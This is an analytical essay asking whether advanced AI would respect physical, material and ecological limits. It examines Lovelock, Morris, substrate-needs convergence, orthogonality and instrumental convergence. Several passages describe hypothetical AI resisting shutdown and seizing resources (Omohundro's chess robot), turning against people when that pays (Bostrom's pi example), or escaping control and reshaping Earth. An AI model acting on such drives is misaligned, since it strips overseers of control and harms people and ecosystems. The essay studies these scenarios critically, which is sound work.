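# Would Advanced AI Learn to Respect Physical and Ecological Limits?

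## What the claim says and what "respecting a limit" can mean

Every AI system depends on chips, the metals in them, electricity and often water for cooling. It also operates on a planet whose living systems people can damage. Some writers expect that a sufficiently capable AI will understand the world well enough to recognise that natural laws, scarce materials and living systems constrain it, and will hold back without being told to. If they are right, more capable AI will also show more environmental restraint, and people will have less need to design that restraint into AI or impose it by law.

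### The claim and who has made it

The strongest form of the claim is an argument about competence. A capable system needs an accurate model of the world, and an accurate model includes the facts that energy is finite, ore deposits run out and crops need pollinators. A system that left these facts out would make plans that fail, which would make it less capable. So the more capable a system becomes, the more closely its actions should fit the limits around it.

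Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who writes about AI, gave a popular version of the claim in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He holds that intelligence brings order to chaos, and that more intelligent beings do so with less waste. Since destroying an ecosystem is wasteful, he concludes, a superintelligent AI "will not want to destroy ecosystems". He calls this the minimum energy principle, and illustrates it with a founder who would rather build a business for $200,000 than for a million. But founders economise on what they pay for, which may not include damage to a river downstream. The thermodynamic principle of the same name doesn't support the claim either, because it describes the state in which a physical system settles, not how much a goal-directed system will consume.

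Other versions of the claim rest on dependence or stability. Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, expects electronic minds to need living things to keep the Earth cool. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, expects reasoning to lead AI to favour stability, because a stable existence serves any long-term goal.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) gives the most mathematical version. It defines a system's intelligence over a period as the useful work the system does divided by the information it processes irreversibly, that is, in ways that physics makes hard to undo. A system that lets its internal structure decay has to rebuild it. In Fagan's proof, rebuilding increases the information processed irreversibly but not the useful work, so the ratio falls. Over long periods, then, efficient systems should tend to preserve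 themselves.

However, the structure they preserve is inside the system, and the proof does not mention forests or fisheries. Fagan recognizes this gap and proposes separate caps on a system's total rate of work and its total rate of irreversible processing, because even a modestly efficient system could consume resources without limit. Fagan also treats systems that preserve themselves well as the harder safety problem. The careful version of the claim therefore supports much less than the popular one.

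O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) expect the opposite. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that developing advanced AI inside a growth-oriented economy is likely to increase environmental risk. They want caps on resource use, and systems that aim for enough instead of the maximum. Another rival view is that intelligence will remove material limits. The essay *Artificial Intelligence*, in the newsletter The Seneca Effect, attributes this view to a book by the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque and attacks it.

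*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) accepts part of that rival view. Extreme technology could merge many separate resource constraints into a single constraint on energy, though waste heat would eventually warm the planet and set a new limit. The paper also makes a point that bears directly on Gawdat's, which is that where firms maximise growth under few legal constraints, extreme efficiency could produce an extreme rebound effect. Savings make an activity cheaper, so people do more of it, and an ecosystem can be ruined even as waste per unit falls. For example, if a process needs half the energy per unit but output triples, total energy use rises by half.

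### Physical limits, material limits and ecological thresholds

The claim gets much of its force from the word "limit", which covers at least three different things.

A physical limit is a bound set by natural law that no system can exceed. A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, turns part of the heat flowing from a hot source to a cold one into work. The largest possible share is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures in kelvin. Between 600 K and 300 K, the limit is 50 per cent, whatever the design or working fluid. It holds without anyone choosing to respect it, so an engineer who has never heard of the formula will still build an engine that converts less than half the heat, and will at most waste effort trying to do better. Staying within the bound is no evidence of restraint, since an engine running at 45 per cent efficiency can still burn all the coal within reach.

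A material limit depends on how much of a substance exists or how fast anyone can supply it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes that producers recover gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, mainly as a by-product of zinc and aluminium, so its supply responds only weakly to its own price, and that China refines over 90 per cent of it. For copper, a new mine takes around 17 years from discovery to production, and average ore grades have fallen 40 per cent since 1991, according to the trade article *Acid test*, which reports on the agency's 2026 minerals outlook. Recycling, substitution or investment can shift limits of this kind. A buyer who ignores a shortage soon pays more or gets no delivery.

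An ecological threshold is a level of use or pollution that people can exceed, but only by damaging a living system or changing its state. In some fisheries, once the stock falls below a certain size, the remaining fish breed too poorly to replace themselves, and the stock may keep shrinking even after fishing stops. Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes has a collapse point of 20,000. If it regrows by 5,000 tonnes a year (in reality regrowth varies with the size of the stock) and the fleet takes 10,000, the stock will reach the collapse point in 16 years, and the fleet can land its full catch every year until then. The collapse may be permanent, and often nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies until the stock has passed it.

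The argument from competence is therefore sound for heat engines, fairly good for copper, and doubtful for fish. People who make the claim often move between these cases without distinguishing them. Gawdat goes from entropy to ecosystems in a few sentences, and Morris lists thermodynamics and resource uncertainty together as things an advanced AI must contend with. It must contend with both, but a system can overuse a living resource for years without meeting any obstacle.

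### Four senses of respect, in one aquifer

"Respect", like "limit", can mean several things. One is knowledge of a limit, which is the ability to state or predict it correctly. Another is feasible planning, which is choosing only plans that can work within the limit. A third is prudent restraint, which is using less now because one's own later goals depend on it. A fourth is concern for its own sake, which is valuing what a limit protects even when doing so brings no other benefit.

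Suppose an AI manages a coastal aquifer, a body of underground water. Rain adds 10 million cubic metres a year. The wells can lift at most 18 million a year, and farms currently take 15 million, so the aquifer loses 5 million a year. It holds 200 million cubic metres of fresh water above the level at which seawater would enter the wells, so at this rate the wells turn salty in 40 years. A wetland fed by the same water dries out after ten years, when the aquifer has lost 50 million cubic metres.

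*Knowledge.* When asked about the aquifer, the system gives all these figures correctly and works out the 40 years. It may still draw up an irrigation schedule whose allocations add up to 20 million cubic metres, more than the wells can lift, because stating a constraint is a separate ability from applying it in the middle of a long task.

*Feasible planning.* This time the schedule is feasible. The system signs a 20-year contract to supply 15 million cubic metres of water a year and delivers the full amount. Half of the fresh water above the salt line is gone when the contract ends, even though the system has met its terms.

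*Prudent restraint.* If the system's goal is instead to supply the farms indefinitely, running the aquifer down to the salt line is a mistake by its own standard, and at some point it has to cut pumping to 10 million. Whether and when it cuts depends on how far ahead its goals reach and how heavily it discounts later payoffs. It could sensibly pump 15 million for another 35 years, keep the last 25 million cubic metres as a margin, and then cut back, which would supply the farms indefinitely but still let the wetland die in year ten.

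*Concern for its own sake.* Only a system that values the wetland, or whatever lives in it, has a reason to stop before year ten even if stopping hurts the farms. This differs from prudence if, for example, somebody builds a desalination plant that can replace the aquifer cheaply. A prudent system would then have no need to save the groundwater and may as well drain it now, while a system that values the wetland would still have a reason to leave the water in place.

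A system can therefore respect a limit in one sense without respecting it in the next. The later senses don't guarantee the earlier ones either. A system could value the wetland but dry it out by accident because it misjudged the recharge rate. A pump with an automatic cut-off stops at the salt line every time, but the switch doesn't respect the limit in any of the four senses. An AI system may likewise hold back because of a rule that somebody else built in, whereas the claim is about what would happen without such a rule.

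### Where a limit can enter training, and where it can drop out

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Much of the text concerns limits, and a model that predicts hydrology textbooks well will be able to reproduce a lot of hydrology. A model could plausibly gain knowledge of limits this way, but that does little to settle how it will use the knowledge, because the same training also makes it better at predicting a drilling company's business plan.

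Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that earned higher scores more likely. The grader may be people, another model, or a program that checks the answer. Developers increasingly run the trained model as an agent, which chooses an action, such as a search, a calculation or a command to a pump controller, receives the outcome, and chooses again until the task is finished.

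Practising on a real aquifer would be slow and risky, so developers can use a simulator, a program that computes what would happen after each action. A simulator contains only the limits that its builders put in. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a design built around a limit on energy. Small computing units on a grid each have an energy budget. They gain energy by compressing and predicting incoming data, and they lose it with every computation, plus a fixed amount just to keep existing. The simulator removes any unit whose budget reaches zero, which enforces the limit even if nothing in a unit represents energy as a concept.

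The kind of limit matters even here. Each location supplies a fixed volume of data per time step, which the units there divide among themselves, and that rule alone doesn't make heavy use now reduce later supply. Units would therefore learn to live within a fixed flow of data but would get no practice at conserving a stock that overuse can destroy. A unit could also improve its compression score by shrinking its network to almost nothing, so the paper sets the energy requirements so that doing this gives no advantage.

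The grader can leave out a limit just as easily. Suppose developers train the aquifer manager on simulated single years and score it on water delivered minus the cost of electricity. One year's overdraft is only 2.5 per cent of the fresh water above the salt line, so they simplify the program by holding the water level constant. If the extra water is worth more than the electricity used to pump it, pumping 15 million cubic metres outscores pumping 10 million in every trial, and training reinforces the overpumping. The resulting model might still explain saltwater intrusion well. Morris, though hopeful about advanced AI, gives a similar example of an AI that is built to maximise engagement and pursues addictive content. Neither example requires reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task, because the model does what the score measures and the score omits the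 limit.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Several bodies of evidence bear on the claim, and they reach different senses of respect.

| Evidence | Sense it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of dependence and resource use | Prudent restraint: when would it serve a planner's goals? | Assumes the goals |
| Record of organisms and human societies | Whether knowledge led to restraint, and occasionally concern | Applies to AI only by analogy |
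| Tests on physical laws and changing systems | Knowledge | Says little about action |
| Tasks with a limit the model can state | Feasible planning | Short tasks, usually with a known limit |
| Simulated fisheries and other shared stocks | Prudent restraint | The simulator's rules and the instructions shape the result |
| Training methods and rules for restraint | Whether designers can produce restraint | Cannot show that it would arise unaided |
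| Statements and behaviour of deployed systems | Knowledge, and some feasible planning | Operators' rules and prices also affect behaviour |

Concern for nature for its own sake is the hardest form of respect to test, because a model trained on human writing can produce a moving defence of wetlands whether or not it would give up reward to save one. In a convincing experiment, protecting the environment would reduce the model's reward and bring it no later benefit. The model would have no instruction to protect the environment and no hint that anyone was grading its environmental conduct.

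## The argument that an AI would protect what it depends on

A system that needs a living planet has a reason to look after it, even if it places no value on any living thing. The best-known argument of this kind comes from James Lovelock (1919–2022), the British scientist who originated the Gaia hypothesis. In *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* (2019), he predicts that today's AI will give rise to electronic beings that design and build themselves and think thousands of times faster than people. He calls them cyborgs, meaning self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials, not people with implants.

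### Lovelock's argument in *Novacene*

The book is conversational and doesn't number its premises, but the argument comes down to five steps:

1. Electronic minds, like people, could not survive on an Earth that became much hotter.
2. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, so the Earth will overheat unless something keeps cooling it.
3. Living things do much of that cooling now.
4. Electronic minds will have no better way to cool the planet, and nowhere better to live.
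5. They will understand all this and act in their own interest.

The cyborgs would therefore preserve organic life. In the terms used earlier, this is a case for prudent restraint. Lovelock states the fourth step almost in passing, writing that the cyborgs will see that "the available mechanism for achieving this is organic life". Herbert Girardet, a writer on ecology, quotes the sentence in The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry*.

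The third step rests on the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the microbiologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. The hypothesis is that living things, air, oceans and rocks together form a self-regulating system that keeps the planet fit for life. One way the system could do this is by removing carbon dioxide, which slows the escape of heat to space. Plants and algae take the gas out of the air, and some of the carbon ends up in rock. In *Gaia's Fever*, an excerpt from the book, Lovelock points to the chalk cliffs at Beachy Head in Sussex, which consist of the packed shells of tiny marine algae. If all the carbon in such rocks had returned to the air, he writes, the Earth would be as hot and dead as Venus.

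Many biologists disliked the idea. Bryan Appleyard, the journalist who shortened and organised the text of *Novacene*, recalls in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Stephen Jay Gould called it "a metaphor, not a mechanism" and that Richard Dawkins thought it conflicted with Darwinian evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring. An organism that worked to cool the planet would help its competitors as much as itself, so selection should not favour that work.

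In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer simulation of a planet with only two species. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect it and cool them. When the planet's star brightens, white daisies do better and spread, so the planet reflects more light and cools. When the star dims, black daisies spread and the planet warms. The temperature stays nearly constant over a wide range of starlight, even though each daisy does nothing but grow where it can. Daisyworld shows that regulation can arise without foresight or sacrifice, but not that the Earth works this way, because Lovelock and Watson chose daisies whose colours stabilise the temperature.

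Lovelock also put a time limit on his argument. He writes that the new beings will need the organic world "initially at least", and his later chapters describe what happens once they no longer need it. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, summarises that later stage. Because they need no oxygen or water, the cyborgs might replace green plants with photovoltaic ones and grow trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would fall and the sky would turn brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die", Lovelock writes, and he doesn't expect the cyborgs to mourn humans.

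The book predicts a period of protection followed by replacement, but it is unclear how long the initial period would last. Powell reports that Lovelock thought the age of the cyborgs could last a billion years or so, whereas Appleyard gives the figure as about a century. Even the longer figure does not show how much of that time would pass before the cyborgs replaced the plants.

### How much heat a machine could stand

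Lovelock's first step rests on what would happen to the oceans, not on chips failing in hot weather. In the excerpt, he sets the limit at an average surface temperature of 47°C. Water evaporates faster as the sea warms, and water vapour traps heat, which warms the sea further. He argues that this loop would run away once the ocean surface reached the forties Celsius, and that the oceans would eventually become supercritical steam, a state between liquid and gas that can dissolve rock. No electronic mind could operate in that, so the first step is sound as far as it goes.

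But the Earth's average temperature is now about 15°C, 32 degrees below the machine's limit of 47°C. Five degrees of warming would severely damage farming and many ecosystems, yet the Earth would still be 27 degrees below the temperature that would endanger the machine. Lovelock thinks the whole surface is very unlikely to get anywhere near 47°C in the imaginable future, though he suggests that 30°C might be a tipping point towards further heating.

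Lovelock answers that a warm planet is more vulnerable to accidents. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the living things that draw down carbon dioxide, and a planet that was already warm might then pass the point of no return before they recovered. This gives a far-sighted machine a reason to keep a safety margin. The size of that margin would depend on how likely such accidents are and how much the machine cares about distant losses. Lovelock gives no figure for either, and his argument doesn't ensure that the machine would choose a margin large enough for coral reefs or people.

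A simpler way for machines to cope with ordinary warming is to cool themselves. Girardet notes that cooling can use about 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity, and that developers are considering putting computers in cold regions, on the ocean floor and even in space. Air conditioning protects only what is inside the building, and it makes the outside hotter if its electricity comes from fossil fuels.

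### Whether cooling the planet takes life

Life may help keep the Earth from overheating. *Atmospheric Evolution* (2017) lists three explanations for why the climate has supported life for some four billion years: luck, regulation by non-living processes, and regulation by life. The main non-living process is the weathering of rock. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate minerals, and the carbon ends up in carbonate rock on the seabed. Weathering speeds up when the planet warms, which removes more carbon dioxide and cools the planet. But plants and microbes also speed up weathering, and shell-building organisms help deposit the carbonate, so scientists find it hard to say how much of this regulation would remain without life.

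Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, simulated the core, mantle, crust and climate of a lifeless Earth from shortly after its formation to an age of five billion years. At 4.5 billion years, the simulated planet matched 19 measured properties of the real pre-industrial Earth, including its surface temperature and carbon dioxide level. They conclude that a planet may not need life to stay habitable, meaning able to hold liquid water on its surface.

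Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that their model may include some of the effect of life that it was meant to leave out. They calibrated it with weathering rates observed on Earth, where vegetation and soil microbes probably raise them. Estimates of how much life speeds up weathering differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, and Earth has no lifeless site for comparison. A prediction from 1989 is that the Earth would be warmer without life, and *A Biotic Habitable Zone* (2023), which simulates microbes on imaginary planets, adopts it as a starting assumption. A weaker version of the third step of Lovelock's argument still holds, which is that life probably cools the Earth. Nobody has established that the Earth would become too hot for machines to survive without it.

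The fourth step is weaker, because machines could cool the Earth themselves. Satellite measurements show that the Earth reflects about 29 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the other 71. The Sun will be 10 per cent brighter in roughly a billion years. To absorb no more energy than it does now, the Earth would then have to absorb 71/1.1, or about 64.5 per cent, of the sunlight and reflect about 35.5 per cent. White daisies or mirrors would achieve this. Lovelock himself suggests that cyborgs might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors, but he apparently does not notice that this would remove much of their need for plants.

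A better defence of the fourth step would be that living systems are cheaper than their substitutes. Forests and plankton maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas somebody has to manufacture, clean and replace mirrors. A machine might keep the living system for that reason, or as a backup because it doesn't fully understand how the system works. Both are real reasons, but, as with the aquifer and the desalination plant, the first lasts only until the substitute becomes cheap enough, and the second only until the machine understands the system well enough to do without it.

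The science writer Tom Chivers raised a broader objection in his UnHerd review of *Novacene*. If the cyborgs are as powerful as Lovelock supposes, Chivers argued, it isn't clear that they need to keep the Earth in any recognisable form. They could strip away the inconveniently warm atmosphere, or turn the planet into memory banks and processors. Chivers also complained that the book has no references, so readers can't tell what the idea is based on.

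Lovelock comes closest to answering this objection in an interview, BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, though the interviewer did not raise it. He says that plants must stay because something has to capture sunlight and turn it into energy and food, and that he can conceive of nowhere in the Solar System better than the Earth. The first reason fails for beings that run on electricity, since solar panels also capture sunlight. The second has some force while the factories that make electronic minds are all on Earth. It is less convincing over the long run, because an airless or freezing world is terrible for an animal but not obviously so for a machine whose main problem is heat. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, a guide to the book, points out that Lovelock's own cyborgs ask at one point why they should stay on Earth at all.

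### Which species, and which people

If all five steps are true, a machine will want a cool planet and will look after the organisms that cool it, which are mostly marine algae, soil microbes and land plants. Losing one species of orchid or river dolphin would make no measurable difference to the temperature, and a planner interested only in carbon could replace a rainforest with a plantation of a single fast-growing tree species. Needing the biosphere for one service gives the machine a reason to protect whatever supplies that service, in the amount needed.

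The plantation might be a mistake, because one disease could wipe out a plantation of a single species, and ecosystems contain dependencies that nobody has mapped. A cautious planner would therefore keep more variety than its current model called for. But that extra variety is insurance against what the planner doesn't know, so its value falls as the planner's knowledge improves. This counts against the expectation that greater intelligence would bring greater protection.

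The case for keeping people is weaker still. Lovelock expects the cyborgs to be "eager to maintain our species as collaborators", and in the BBC interview he explains that humans serve the planet more through their intelligence than their metabolism. But he also expects the cyborgs to be so much faster than us that they will see us roughly as we see plants, and to put live humans on show as Kew Gardens does with its collections. Intelligence is the main contribution he assigns to people, and the cyborgs would have far more of it. A machine that cared only about temperature could also see people as a threat, because they have been burning fossil fuels.

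### Morris's framework: an AI that lives like a plant

Andréa Morris, a science journalist, reaches a hopeful conclusion with a different argument. Her 2025 framework starts from how organisms get their energy. Heterotrophs, such as animals and fungi, must consume other organisms or what those organisms produce. Autotrophs, such as trees and algae, make their own food using sunlight or inorganic chemicals. Morris thinks people, being heterotrophs, wrongly assume that every intelligent being must compete as they do, and build that assumption into AI through its training and incentives.

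Morris argues that every intelligent system, whatever else it wants, needs to go on existing, keep some freedom of action and continue to acquire knowledge. She therefore expects an AI to favour stability within the physical limits it faces. In her view, conflict is wasteful and unpredictable, so a rational AI would avoid it where it could. It would redesign itself as what she calls a superautotroph, replacing grid power and fossil fuels with its own solar cells, nuclear fusion or artificial photosynthesis. It would also move to hardware that doesn't depend on scarce materials. With its needs met, it would have little reason to take anything from others, though Morris expects it to defend itself if threatened.

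A separate argument for keeping people is that human experience, such as what it is like to see blue, is a kind of knowledge that an AI can't inspect from outside. The AI could never be sure that it had reproduced everything of value in that experience. Since it wants knowledge and can't undo an extinction, its safest policy is to preserve humans. It would also leave them free, because coercion would spoil the experience it was trying to preserve.

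A reader can check some of these steps. Staying in existence helps with most goals, and the large literature on instrumental convergence, discussed in the next section, starts from this idea. It also makes sense to avoid destroying something irreplaceable before knowing its worth, provided that keeping it takes few resources. That condition is the weak point, because a system that sought knowledge only as a means to some other goal might decide that a small human population, or detailed records of one, was enough insurance.

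Morris also compares AI to plants. They flourish without eating other organisms, so she infers that an AI with its own energy supply would be similarly peaceful. But plants compete for light, water and space, as she acknowledges, and a tree can kill a seedling by shading it. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic microbes, which also made their own food, filled the air with oxygen that was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. Similarly, an AI that covered the land with solar panels would take the light that forests and crops need.

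The biggest problem with this argument is that an AI may stop depending on living things. In Lovelock's account, electronic minds protect living things because they depend on them, and the protection ends when photovoltaic equipment replaces plants. Morris expects the AI to be peaceful once it is self-sufficient, with photovoltaics as one of the means. The self-sufficiency that removes a motive for conflict in her framework would therefore also remove Lovelock's motive for protection. Her argument from human experience still applies, but it covers beings that have experiences, so it gives no direct reason to save a peat bog or the soil microbes that may be helping to cool the planet. Morris describes the framework as speculative and proposes an experiment to test whether AI systems settle into stable behaviour, but reports no results.

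### Power stations, chip factories and people

A more practical version of the argument starts from AI's dependence on human industry and does not rely on Gaia or plants. AI runs on chips and electricity from an industry with a long chain of specialised suppliers, all run by people. An AI that wrecked this industry, or killed the people who run it, would soon stop working. Morris adds that today's models also depend on maintenance and human-generated data. Lovelock argues that components such as ultrafine wires of pure metal do not occur in nature, so electronic life could not have begun without people.

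For now this is correct, and it is probably the most solid dependence in the whole discussion. It persists as automation advances until machines can do every essential job, and it may then disappear quite suddenly. If keeping a data centre supplied takes a hundred essential kinds of work and machines can do 90 of them, the system still can't survive without people, because everything stops if any one of the other ten stops. Stockpiles also matter, because a system with ten years of spare parts and a secure power supply could survive a nine-year interruption.

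As more work is automated, the system needs fewer people. If ten kinds of work remain and 50,000 technicians can do them, a self-interested system has reason to keep those technicians healthy and willing to work, along with the people who feed and house them. It has no comparable reason to protect the other eight billion people. Some of them might retaliate if it harmed them, but fear of retaliation is a different motive from dependence, and better defences would weaken that fear.

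This version also does little to show that an AI would respect ecological limits. The AI would protect power stations, mines and factories, which are among the main sources of pressure on living systems. It would still depend on nature indirectly, because chip factories need workers, workers need food, and many crops need pollinating insects. An AI that traced this chain would have a reason to look after bees near farmland, but much less reason to look after a wetland that stood in the way of a new power line. Girardet makes a related complaint about *Novacene*, that Lovelock may have overlooked the machines' own ever-growing demand for electricity.

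### Substrate-needs convergence

The systems theorist Forrest Landry also starts from physical needs but reaches the opposite conclusion. Landry's theory, which Remmelt Ellen has explained and defended to a wider audience, is called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material a system runs on, such as silicon for a computer or carbon-based cells for an animal. According to the theory, an AI that can maintain and reproduce itself will gradually reshape the Earth to suit its machinery, whatever goals its builders gave it, and make the planet uninhabitable for biological life.

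*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, divides the reasoning into nine steps. It treats the AI as a population of parts, such as programs, chips and factories. No system can foresee all the effects of its actions, and one that repairs and upgrades itself keeps changing in unexpected ways. It learns new code, assembles hardware slightly differently and connects old parts in new ways. A few of these changes make a part better at lasting, growing or getting copied. Such parts become more common even if the whole system gains nothing, as cancer cells do in a body. Over a long enough time, selection favours parts that arrange their surroundings to meet their own needs, which are unlike ours. Making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Life dies out as a side effect that no part of the AI planned.

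The summary also says that humans might escape a similar fate because they depend on their environment and their experience of local collapses pushes them towards restraint. Lovelock and Landry therefore largely agree that dependence encourages restraint, but disagree about whether an AI would be dependent in this way.

Two of the nine steps are especially doubtful. One is that machines and organisms have fundamentally incompatible needs, which the summary treats as uncontroversial. Chip factories already operate near cities with their furnaces and toxic gases behind walls, so conditions deadly to organisms can be confined to a building. For the conclusion to follow, the walls have to fail or the factories have to take up almost all the space, and the theory relies on unending growth to bring this about.

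The other is the fifth step, which commenters on the summary, including a defender of the theory, singled out as the crux. It states that an AI would need more control to hold its parts to their original goals than any system could have. Suppose, for example, that one part in a million has changed so that it multiplies 1 per cent faster than the rest in each round of copying. Left alone, such parts would equal the others in number after about 1,400 rounds. If the AI finds and removes a share d of them every round, and their growth advantage is s, they spread only if (1 + s) × (1 − d) is greater than 1. For an advantage of 1 per cent, removing slightly under 1 per cent of them per round would stop the spread.

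Control looks easy in this example. Defenders of the theory would reply that the AI must first recognise the harmful parts, and that selection favours the parts that escape notice, for which d is close to zero. So the dispute is over whether an AI could detect every kind of change that matters, early enough, for as long as it exists.

Critics in the discussion beneath the summary point out that engineers keep failure rates low in very complicated systems by using backups, leaving safety margins and correcting small errors before they build up. They argue that a superintelligent AI should be better at this than people, and one critic remarked that the theory seems to assume an incompetent superintelligence. The defenders answer that such methods work best on systems that stay the same, like aircraft software, whereas a learning AI keeps changing. They also cite Boeing, where a door came off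 an aircraft in flight even after two fatal crashes had led to closer scrutiny.

The fifth step requires that control must eventually fail everywhere, but the Boeing case shows only that it sometimes fails. The summary leaves the proof out of its scope. When a commenter asked for a link to it, a defender replied that readers would first have to spend considerable time understanding the shape of the argument. Until someone produces a proof others can check, it is reasonable to treat the theory as describing one way a well-intentioned AI could go wrong, and to reject the claim that it inevitably would.

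Another reply is that machines don't have to use the Earth. The rest of the solar system has vast amounts of energy and raw material, and no living things. If the machines left, they would lose any reason to keep the Earth cool, but also much of their reason to consume it. Defenders of the theory respond that a population of parts doesn't make decisions as a group. Some parts might leave, while others would stay where the factories and power supplies already are. Keeping them all off the Earth would require an AI with firm control over its parts, so the reply will persuade only those who already doubt the fifth step.

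## Why a well-informed planner may still exhaust a resource

An AI that depends on a forest or a fishery has a reason to protect it only if protection serves the AI's goals. The arguments from dependence don't establish what those goals are or how much the AI cares about the next century compared with next year. Philosophers have argued at length about the goals. In the 1970s, economists worked out how the weight given to the future affects the harvesting of fish and whales, and their results give much less support than one might expect to the claim that advanced AI would learn to respect ecological limits.

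### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On his view, a superhumanly intelligent AI could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind with too little memory to hold a complicated goal, or one that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

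The thesis is about what is possible, which is that a system can understand a wetland without wanting to keep it. The manager of the coastal aquifer could have a final goal of delivering water, preserving marsh birds or cutting the electricity bill, and the same knowledge of hydrology would help it achieve any of them. The thesis doesn't imply that an AI will have strange goals, or that designers can't give it good ones.

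Some intermediate steps help with nearly every goal, so an AI's behaviour may be partly predictable even if its final goal is unknown. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called the tendencies to take such steps drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to resist, and it plays better with more computers, so it has a reason to get them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy available to do work. The goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to avoid hurting anyone while acquiring these resources. Bostrom later named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of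 intermediate goals consists of self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Omohundro's drives also include efficiency, which partly fits Gawdat's view that intelligent beings waste less. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expects such systems to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count towards their goals, but also to seek more joules and atoms. He expects them to prefer getting these early, because they can then use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them.

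An AI with a modest goal might still exhaust a resource. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep recounting them, since each count slightly raises its confidence that the total is right. It would continue only as long as counting used up nothing it cared about, so even a small penalty for each joule used could stop it. Bostrom also accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or whose rivals already hold the resources.

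Instrumental convergence can also favour conservation. An AI that will need timber in 50 years has an instrumental reason to keep a forest standing. Bostrom warns that such reasons last only as long as the situation that produces them. In his example, an AI that calculates digits of pi cooperates with people while that helps. If it came to expect more digits from destroying the people, its conduct would change at once, and this would require no change in its goal or intelligence.

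### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make the most careful objection to this view in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They think the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They argue that people can reflect on their goals and revise them on ethical grounds, so an AI that surpasses people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too. They ask why an AI built to play Go could work out that it won't win after being switched off, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking one.

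In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied with an ecological example. An AI that maximises paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard of "better" is the number of paperclips, and switching goals would nearly always mean fewer of them, so it keeps the goal it has. Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts ecosystem preservation, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The first AI would then rewrite its goal, but only because doing so would result in more paperclips.

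The reply assumes that the AI has no standard apart from its goal. Moral realists would deny this, because they hold that some things are good or bad whatever anybody thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of converging on them, and that a genuine moral agent would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström says this requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning about paperclips.

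The requirement that knowledge must compel action is the hardest to meet. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that sincerely judging an act to be wrong necessarily brings at least a minimal motivation not to do it. A minimal motivation may not be enough, because an AI could be slightly motivated to spare a wetland and much more strongly motivated to drain it.

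The deeper problem, Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how intelligent agents will behave. If someone writes excellent ethics papers but feels no pull to act on them, an internalist will conclude that this person doesn't sincerely make moral judgements, but the person is no less intelligent. Likewise, if a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude only that its declaration was insincere.

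Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, around 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

Even if the Tall Order holds, the result may not be good for ecosystems. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral AI would then have reason to turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains or peat bogs. For an AI's intelligence to lead it to protect living systems through morality, objective morality would also have to value those systems highly.

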